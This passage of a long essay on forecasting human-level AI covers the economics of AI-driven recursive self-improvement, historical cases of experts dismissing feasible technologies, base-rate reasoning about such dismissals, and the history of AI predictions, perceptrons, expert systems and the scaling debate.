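Experiments also take time. If a project needs nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for cells to grow, a machine that thought infinitely fast would still take a month, making the project only ten times faster. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to computer programs, where speeding up nine-tenths of the work makes the whole program at most ten times faster. A better researcher can shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments or running several at once, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years still takes five years. So machines might surpass people quickly in mathematics, which needs few experiments, and much more slowly in medicine.

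### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies now use their own systems to develop new ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote all their own code in its early days, then used chatbots for short pieces, and by 2025–2026 had coding agents that wrote entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites company figures showing that Claude models write 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5%, and that the amount of code per person has grown eightfold. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August.

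These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, but more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. They start from the efficiency of algorithms, which doubles when engineers can train an equally capable system with half the computation. Progress accelerates by itself if

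*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. *e* measures how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and *c* measures how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this scale *c* is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points. The threshold for *e* is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each additional point. At that threshold, a gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by 1%, which makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, so the loop sustains itself.

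Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one appeared in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% a point.

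The result depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year instead of three. At that rate, if research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They call their calculation very rough, and they expect *e* is rising because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

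Efficiency can keep improving even if it falls short of the threshold. If the speed of improvement rises only with the square root of efficiency, percentage growth slows, but efficiency still quadruples each time the elapsed time doubles. People can also keep adding researchers and computers, as they have done so far.

An acceleration could also begin and then fade. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. If half of the computation comes from a process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. Experiments may be a bottleneck too, since by one estimate OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other development work. Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow "unquestionably" once machines could design better machines, but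 any of these obstacles could prevent it.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. Machines might then become far better than people at designing algorithms but still fall short of human-level AI because they would not match people in messier work.

Two of the paper's authors discussed its results in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They consider none of the evidence for these obstacles overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a sustained rapid acceleration.

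## Technical goals that experts dismissed

Twentieth-century engineers and physicists reached several goals that eminent scientists had dismissed, in one case only weeks earlier. People who expect human-level AI often cite these cases against sceptics who say it will never happen. How much the cases prove depends on what the experts said and why, but quotations tend to change in the retelling. The biographer John Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that sayings by the physicist Ernest Rutherford "alter with time and country". In one popular story, the Astronomer Royal Sir Harold Spencer Jones declares that "space travel is bunk" a few weeks before the first satellite launch. Mike Dworetsky of University College London pointed out in a 2004 letter to *Times Higher Education* that the quotation is inaccurate and that the speaker was a different Astronomer Royal.

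### Newcomb on flying machines

In October 1903 Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution tested an aeroplane meant to carry a pilot, and it fell into the Potomac River. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb then argued in a magazine that trying to build such a machine was probably hopeless. He reprinted the essay, with material from a second magazine, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

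Newcomb rejected the argument that people must be able to do whatever a bird can do. He reasoned that a bird has its own brain, but an aeroplane needs a pilot, who adds about 150 pounds and does nothing to hold the machine up.

Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²). He imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch case and able to carry a button but nothing heavier. Suppose this machine weighs a quarter as much as the button. At *s* times the size, it could lift the weight of 1.25*s*² buttons in total, but it would itself weigh as much as 0.25*s*³ buttons. It could carry three buttons at twice the size and four at four times the size, but at five times the size it could lift only itself. Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size could carry a person.

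The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed. A wing's lift is proportional to its area multiplied by the square of its speed through the air, so a machine twice as large can support its extra weight by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed helps, and he estimated that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. But he thought nobody could land such a machine, because speed alone keeps it up. Once the pilot stops, he wrote, "he falls a dead mass". Pilots solve this problem by touching down while the aeroplane is still moving fast, then slowing to a halt on the ground.

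Alexander Graham Bell had suggested another way around the size argument, which was to change the design as the machine grew so that it worked like many small ones. Newcomb agreed that this would avoid the problem, but he couldn't see how to combine the small machines' forces.

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew a machine of wood, cloth and wire, and within two years they had flown 24 miles. Newcomb had considered steam and electric power, but the Wrights used a petrol engine, which was already common in cars. They flew without the kinds of discovery he thought flight would require, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

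Later writers broadened Newcomb's claim. In The Spectator's *Going Up* (1957), a reviewer wrote that he had ruled out heavier-than-air flight as contrary to the laws of physics. Newcomb was talking only about known materials and forces, and he thought people might discover others in the new century. This makes his mistake smaller, but he was still wrong, because the Wrights' machine used only known materials and forces.

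### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and knew that it held an enormous amount of energy. On 11 September 1933 he opened a discussion on turning one element into another at the British Association's meeting in Leicester, which *Nature* reported in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). The next day *The Times* quoted him at more length, reporting that he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the newspaper's account.

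He meant firing protons at atoms with the new accelerator of John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, over thirty times the energy of a proton accelerated through half a million volts. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, and most protons lose their energy before they hit a nucleus. Only about one proton in a hundred million succeeded, so the experimenters put in about three million times as much energy as they got out.

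Rutherford was right about protons. He also qualified the remark with the words "with our present knowledge", according to Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed*. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) dropped the qualification and told readers in New Zealand that experiments "had proved to be moonshine the hopes" of releasing the atom's energy.

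Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, avoided this difficulty because they have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. According to a reader's comment on *Advent calendar #23*, which cites Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Rutherford's remark bothered the physicist Leo Szilard. Later in 1933, while waiting for a traffic light in London, Szilard thought of a chain reaction. If a neutron splits a nucleus and two new neutrons come out, those can split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the number is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Nobody has to supply energy for each collision, so the inefficiency of proton beams no longer matters.

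Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. According to Science News, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi split uranium with neutrons in 1934 but believed he had made a new, heavier element. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken apart, but nobody pursued the idea. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann repeated the discovery in 1938, Lise Meitner worked out what had happened, and Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942.

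The historian of science John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford was mistaken. As *Advent calendar #23* reports, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that Rutherford worried about the energy being released before people had learned to live in peace. But in 1923, nine years before the discovery of the neutron, the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* had already reported his doubts that anyone could tame the atom. His motives in 1933 remain uncertain. If Jenkin is right, the speech is a warning that experts don't always say in public what they think, rather than a case of an expert misjudging what was feasible.

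### Woolley and De Forest on space travel

Rocket engineers once told Time magazine that they could reach the Moon with $4 billion and an effort like the one that built the atomic bomb. Many astronomers were less confident. When Richard Woolley landed in London in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about space travel.

The surviving accounts of Woolley's answer differ. Time's *Utter Bilge?* quotes him as saying "It's utter bilge", as if he meant space travel itself. Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, wrote that Woolley called "all this talk of interplanetary travel" bilge. Dworetsky's version also refers to what people were writing about space travel, and it adds that going to the Moon "would cost as much as a major war".

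Reviewing a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936, Woolley had called the idea impracticable because of fundamental technical difficulties, although the book's author had asked readers to remember that people once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. By 1956 he instead doubted that anybody would "ever put up enough money", according to *Time*.

Woolley's estimate of the cost was fairly good. According to a letter in the journal Inference, the Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion, nearly five times what the engineers had asked for. The Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion. Dworetsky says Woolley also knew that scientists planned to launch small satellites, and thinks his only failure was not foreseeing that a great power would spend so much on prestige. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the rivalry that followed led to the spending on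 Apollo.

Lee de Forest, who had invented an early vacuum tube that made radio broadcasting possible, made a more sweeping claim in an American government broadcast in February 1957. He called a crewed trip to the Moon and back "a wild dream worthy of Jules Verne" and said that it would never happen "regardless of all future scientific advances", according to the Associated Press report reproduced in Snopes' *Did the ‘Father of Radio’ Say Man Would Never Reach the Moon?* (2019). Apollo 11 made the trip twelve years later.

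The report contains no calculation to support this. De Forest accepted that rockets could reach orbit, since he expected the first satellite to fly that year, as it did. A satellite close to the Earth travels at nearly 8 kilometres per second, and a rocket needs to reach about 11 to get to the Moon. Landing and returning require a far bigger rocket, but the principles are the same.

### Bethe and Peierls on the neutrino

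In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carries off the energy that seems to disappear in some radioactive decays. This particle, the neutrino, has no electric charge and hardly ever interacts with matter. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated how rarely it does. According to Science News, stopping a neutrino would take a tank of liquid hydrogen about a thousand light years wide. Bethe and Peierls concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

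A rough calculation shows why this seemed safe. Six million billion miles is about 10¹⁹ metres, so a neutrino crossing one metre of matter has about one chance in 10¹⁹ of reacting. A gram of radium and its decay products, a very strong source for the time, emit roughly 10¹¹ neutrinos a second. A metre-thick layer of matter around the radium would catch about one every three years, and nobody could have picked out such a rare event from the effects of other radiation.

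Close to a large nuclear reactor, about 10¹⁷ neutrinos pass through every square metre each second. With the same one chance in 10¹⁹ of a reaction, a detector a metre across should record one about every 100 seconds. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan put tanks of water beside a reactor in South Carolina and, in 1956, reported a few events an hour. They distinguished these from background radiation by looking for two flashes a few millionths of a second apart, which a neutrino reaction produces and most other events do not.

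Bethe and Peierls correctly estimated the small chance that any one neutrino would interact with matter, but they had no source that produced enough neutrinos to make up for it. Such a source depended on the discovery that uranium could be split, which Szilard was also missing. Reines later said that he tried to detect the neutrino because everybody had told him it was impossible.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

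| Who dismissed the goal | What the dismissal left out | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Larger aeroplanes can fly faster and can land while moving | False premise |
| Rutherford | Neutrons can keep a reaction going by themselves | True limit on one method, and a missing discovery |
| Woolley | A government would pay for prestige | False premise about politics |
| De Forest | He gave no detailed reason | Unsupported claim |
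| Bethe and Peierls | Reactors produce vast numbers of neutrinos | Missing discovery |

A critic can find a false premise without waiting for new science. For example, an engineer reading Newcomb in 1903 could have asked why the pilot had to stop before reaching the ground.

When experts mistake a limit on one method for a limit on all methods, the error is harder to notice, because their reasoning about that method may be sound. Science News gives an example from 1835, when the philosopher Auguste Comte argued that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. Nobody could collect a sample from a star, but within a few decades astronomers were identifying the elements in stars from the colours of their light. Some arguments against thinking machines have the same fault. For instance, Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt that programmers could write down common sense as rules, but those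 reasons don't apply to machines that learn from examples.

Even a careful expert may have no way to see a mistake that comes from an undiscovered fact. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, in which someone reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for important ones that nobody has found yet. He distinguished it from a failure of nerve, in which someone has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Newcomb's mistake was a failure of nerve, and Bethe and Peierls's was a failure of imagination. Woolley's fits neither category well, because the fact he missed was about governments.

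Clarke's distinction matters because only a failure of nerve shows that an expert reasoned badly. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how often the other kind of failure occurs. He wanted cases in which a pessimist was wrong but had the better argument given the evidence at the time. To keep the search fair, he suggested excluding technologies that took more than about seventy years to arrive.

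He could think of only two candidates. Lord Kelvin had estimated that the Sun was about sixty million years old, which was far too low because nobody knew that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion. Fermi had put the chance of nuclear weapons at about 10%. Yudkowsky came to think this might have been reasonable, because every route to such weapons may depend on the Earth having enough of one scarce form of uranium. Bethe and Peierls are a third case, and perhaps a better one, because they were pessimistic about what experimenters could do.

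Readers of the post suggested other examples, including graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Theory implied that two-dimensional crystals were unstable, yet Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004. One reader explained that the theory was correct for sheets of essentially infinite size. Another replied that loose graphene does tend to roll up, and that the pessimists had forgotten that people could put it on a backing. According to both explanations, the theory was correct, but the conclusion that people could not make graphene was wrong. The Ingenia theorem, about learning to imitate people, leaves a similar gap between what it proves and what engineers need.

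It also matters whether the experts were speaking about their own fields. Newcomb and Woolley were astronomers and de Forest worked on radio, whereas Rutherford, Bethe and Peierls were talking about nuclear physics, their own field, and their calculations have held up. Snopes concludes that people who excel in one science aren't necessarily good at predicting another. Six people are too few to prove this, but it would be odd to treat an astronomer's opinion of aeroplanes as typical of expert judgement.

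### Dismissals that held, and a promise still unmet

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines. It also stopped accepting solutions to three old problems in geometry: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle with ruler and compass.

The Academy was right about all four, but it had no proof that any of them was impossible and relied largely on a long record of failed attempts. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that ruler and compass cannot double the cube or trisect every angle. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, which rules out a machine that produces more energy than it takes in. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that ruler and compass cannot square the circle.

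Newcomb compared flight to the geometry problems, suggesting that engineers might one day have to give up in the same way. His analogy failed, but the same essay contains a dismissal that has held. Some inventors hoped to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell. Newcomb called the idea futile because no known material could stand the pressure. The atmosphere pushes on each square metre of such a shell with the weight of about ten tonnes, while each cubic metre of empty space provides only about 1.2 kilograms of lift. More than a century later, nobody has made a vacuum balloon that floats in ordinary air.

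Among more recent examples, Yudkowsky mentions Uri Geller, who said he could bend spoons with his mind, and hydrino theory, which claims that hydrogen can drop below its lowest known energy state and release useful power. Scientists dismissed both, and neither dismissal has turned out to be wrong.

Fusion power is a closer comparison to human-level AI than perpetual motion is, because fusion and reasoning both occur in nature, in the Sun and in people, while perpetual motion does not. Fusion has powered the Sun for billions of years, and people set it off in a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that researchers would learn to control it within two decades. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the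 grid. No fusion power station supplies electricity yet.

Birds are proof that flight is possible, and the Sun is proof that fusion is. People learned to fly within a few years of Newcomb's essay, but they have been working on fusion power for more than seventy years. This is partly because engineers face obstacles that the natural example doesn't. A star's own gravity holds its fuel together, and no power station can use gravity that way.

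### What a list of errors leaves out

Collections of failed predictions are popular, and the online essay *Overconfident Pessimism* links to six of them as a remedy for people who say "impossible" too easily. They may help, but we can't use them to estimate how often experts who say "impossible" are wrong, because nobody includes the times the experts were right, which don't make good stories.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people pursue 200 goals, of which 100 are feasible and 100 are not, so the odds are even beforehand. Experts dismiss 20% of the feasible goals and 80% of the infeasible ones, which makes 20 wrong dismissals and 80 right ones. Of the 100 goals they dismiss, 20 are feasible. In symbols,

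P(feasible | dismissed) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2

A dismissal therefore lowers the chance that a goal is feasible from 50% to 20%. But someone who collects only the 20 mistaken dismissals may conclude that a dismissal is no evidence against a goal, or even that it is evidence the goal is feasible.

The result depends on how often experts dismiss goals of each kind:

| Feasible goals dismissed | Infeasible goals dismissed | Chance that a dismissed goal is feasible |
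|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |

The two groups of experts in the first two rows each make 20 errors, so lists of their errors would be the same length. To see that the first group's dismissals are valuable evidence and the second group's are worthless, a reader also needs to know how many dismissals were correct.

According to Clarke's first law, an elderly and distinguished scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. If a goal is as likely to be feasible as not before experts judge it, the law holds only if they dismiss feasible goals much more often than infeasible ones, which would make their dismissal evidence that the goal is feasible. A list of experts' errors can't establish this pattern.

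Other evidence still counts. Suppose the argument from evolution has convinced you that human-level AI is 90% likely to be feasible, and you then hear that experts as reliable as those in the first row dismiss it. The chance falls to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. You would have good reason to be less sure, but you would still think it more likely feasible than not. In practice experts disagree about AI, and dismissal by some of them is weaker evidence than dismissal by all of them would be.

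One success refutes the claim that nobody will ever achieve a goal, but only a proof can confirm it, however many attempts fail. The number of dismissals known to be wrong can therefore only grow, while many correct ones are never confirmed. Yudkowsky's limit of about seventy years helps because it sets a date after which a dismissal counts as having held.

### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

Scoring every forecast in an old list avoids picking out only the memorable cases. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright published an assessment of the list in 2002. His judges found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and had come true on time. About 80% of those in computing and communications met that standard, but in every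 other field fewer than half did.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found them quite accurate overall. The two studies differ in subject, period and the judges' criteria for success, so neither gives a general success rate for technology forecasts.

Albright's high score for computing does not carry over easily to human-level AI. The price of computing fell steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend and ask what cheaper machines would make practical. Nobody in 1967 had a similar trend for reasoning. The low scores in other fields give optimists reason for caution, because Kahn and Wiener had called every item on their list very likely.

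Both studies scored forecasts that something would happen. To measure how reliable predictions of "never" are, a researcher would have to collect dismissals without knowing which had proved correct, including forgotten ones, and then check them all. People can do this on a small scale with their own predictions. *Overconfident Pessimism* advises them to record plenty of negative predictions along with the positive ones, and anyone who does this will have a list that includes the correct dismissals too.

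## Forecasts and abandoned methods in the history of AI

AI researchers have missed the dates by which they promised human-level machines, and critics have dismissed work that later succeeded. Researchers have also abandoned several methods but kept trying to build thinking machines with others. One of the abandoned methods came back to dominate the field.

### Early promises

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked for funding to bring ten people to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for a summer. They expected significant progress on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined this proposal and four other well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models predict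 better than expert judgement does.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both predictions came true, but only after about 40 years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

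Herbert Simon wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 no computer could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the prediction Simon published himself is better evidence of what leading researchers believed.

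### Early dismissals

Hubert Dreyfus attacked such predictions in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), and he was right that they would not come true on time. On chess, he wrote only that no program could yet play decently and that a ten-year-old had beaten one of the leading ones. In 1967 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology arranged a game between Dreyfus and a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. People often say he had claimed that a computer would never play good chess, but he complained in print that he had never said computers couldn't learn to play.

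Dreyfus expected AI to reach its limits soon, partly because good chess players see at once which part of the board matters, without working through every possibility. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion by examining around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have described human players correctly, but a machine didn't have to play the way they do.

The most influential dismissal came from the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He approved of automation for particular jobs and of computer models of the brain, but he was disappointed by the work meant to connect them, which aimed at general-purpose robots. Researchers had told him to expect all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, but he found that their discoveries had fallen far short of their promises. Most British universities then lost their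 funding for AI.

Lighthill's main objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹⁰ ten-step plans, and a program that searches through them soon runs out of time. This was a fair criticism of the programs of 1973, but later programs learned which possibilities to ignore. AlphaZero beat the strongest conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. Lighthill's pessimism about general-purpose robots has held up better than his critics expected, since nobody has built one that matches a person.

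### Do predictions follow a pattern?

A few famous quotations could give a misleading picture of what people expected. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

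Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range makes the work seem important but spares the forecaster from being proved wrong soon. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. There was little support for the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

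Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The wide disagreement among the predictions doesn't depend on that comparison. The 95 predictions also leave out people who thought AI impossible or had no idea when it would come, because they gave no date.

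People usually become good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", a large amount of familiar work, from "insight", a new idea. Forecasters can often estimate how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. Anyone who predicts human-level AI by extending a trend is therefore assuming that the remaining work is grind.

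### Perceptrons

Today's neural networks developed from a method that many researchers abandoned in the 1970s. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple patterns. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results and output "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. After an error, it changed the weights slightly. *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

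In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a machine with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple tasks. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should say yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The four possible inputs require

0 ≤ *t*,  *w*₁ > *t*,  *w*₂ > *t*,  *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The middle two conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four.

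An extra layer solves the problem. One unit turns on if at least one input is 1, another turns on if both are, and a final unit turns on if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile". Nobody then had a good way to train such a network. A unit with a threshold switches abruptly, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the answer and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

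Researchers solved this by using units that respond smoothly, so that gradient descent can adjust every weight according to its effect on the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the technique widely known in 1986. Networks with many layers still needed more data and faster computers than researchers had, and many of them turned to other methods in the 1990s. In *Deep learning*, a critical review from 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus says that training networks with several layers was an old idea that more computing power and data had made practical for the first time. The theorem about single-layer perceptrons still holds, but it never applied to neural networks in general.

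### Hand-written rules and expert systems

Programs that reasoned with hand-written rules did well in small artificial worlds. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss toy blocks in English and move them on request, but it could not handle anything outside that world. Real situations have far more possibilities to search and far more exceptions to write down, as Lighthill and Dreyfus had each pointed out.

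The builders of expert systems responded by giving up breadth. They interviewed specialists in one subject and turned the answers into hundreds of rules of the form "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". In an evaluation published in 1979, judges who didn't know who had chosen each treatment rated 65% of the choices made by a program called MYCIN as acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for the medical school's specialists. But MYCIN's rules covered only certain infections, and hospitals never adopted it for routine use.

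Companies adopted expert systems in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed, and it saved the company millions of dollars a year. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to change about half of them every year as products changed. Other companies had the same trouble with maintenance, and their systems gave absurd answers to questions just outside their subject. The market collapsed at the end of the decade. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) blames over-promising for several such "winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply.

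Attempts to build a general reasoner from hand-written rules stalled, but symbolic methods are still widely used. According to AAAI, programs that solve logical puzzles like the party problem now help engineers verify computer chips and software. Researchers also combine symbolic methods with neural networks. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof used a network to propose steps in a mathematical proof and a symbolic program to check them. The proposed steps don't all have to be correct, because the checker rejects every mistake.

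### The dispute about scale

Language models have improved largely because companies trained bigger ones on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting the next token fell by about 11% each time they used ten times as much computation. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Further gains therefore become expensive, and people disagree about whether this method, or something close to it, can produce human-level AI before it becomes unaffordable.

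Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, thinks that language models will not get there. One of his arguments is about errors. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model never recovers, then an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model never recovers from an error. Since 2024, companies have trained models to work through problems at length before answering, and these models often notice their own mistakes. If they corrected nine errors in ten, the success rate for 5,000 tokens would rise to 61%. The argument therefore explains why long tasks are hard for a model that can't check its work, but it doesn't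 prove that every language model must fail at them.

LeCun also compares the amount of data that models and children learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. People who are blind from birth reason well, so the amount of visual data cannot be what matters most, but blind children still touch things, move around and find out what their actions do. LeCun argues more broadly that a learner needs a model of how the world works, which text alone may not provide.

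AAAI's panel of 24 experienced researchers similarly says in its chapter on robots that a system that only reads or watches cannot learn how to act for itself. The panel nevertheless finds no intrinsic obstacle to building a robot with human-level intelligence. LeCun is also optimistic about machines, since he objects only to one method and is working on another.

Other critics object to neural networks more generally. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) calls them poor candidates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued that such systems make foolish errors when a scene differs from their training data. One mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and much more capable systems followed. Progress therefore did not stop where Marcus's title implied, although unfamiliar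 situations still cause errors.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that current models succeed because people choose the problem, put it into a suitable form, design the network and supply the data, leaving the machine only simple calculations. This is a good reason not to credit a model with abilities that its designers supplied. It is less convincing as evidence of a permanent barrier, because companies now use models to write code and run experiments for later models. How much of the human contribution machines can take over is an open question.

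People who expect further progress usually rely on trends. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate how well models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs, collecting over 60,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Success means work of "minimally sufficient quality". The researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so the projection leaves out much of what people do.

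In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the trend but lists reasons it might not continue. Models might find it harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less text to learn from. They might need a kind of continuous memory that their builders can't improvise, or the supply of computing power might stop growing fast enough. On the other hand, AI that helps develop AI could speed up progress. He gives a 25% chance that machines will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

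The dispute is hard to settle because the method keeps changing. AI systems in 2026 still contain large language models, but they also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, search the web and run programs. If such a system reached human level, optimists could say that scaling had worked, and critics could say that scaling had needed the additions they recommended.

### What researchers say about current methods

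For the same report, AAAI asked its community how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel identified, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning after training. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks".

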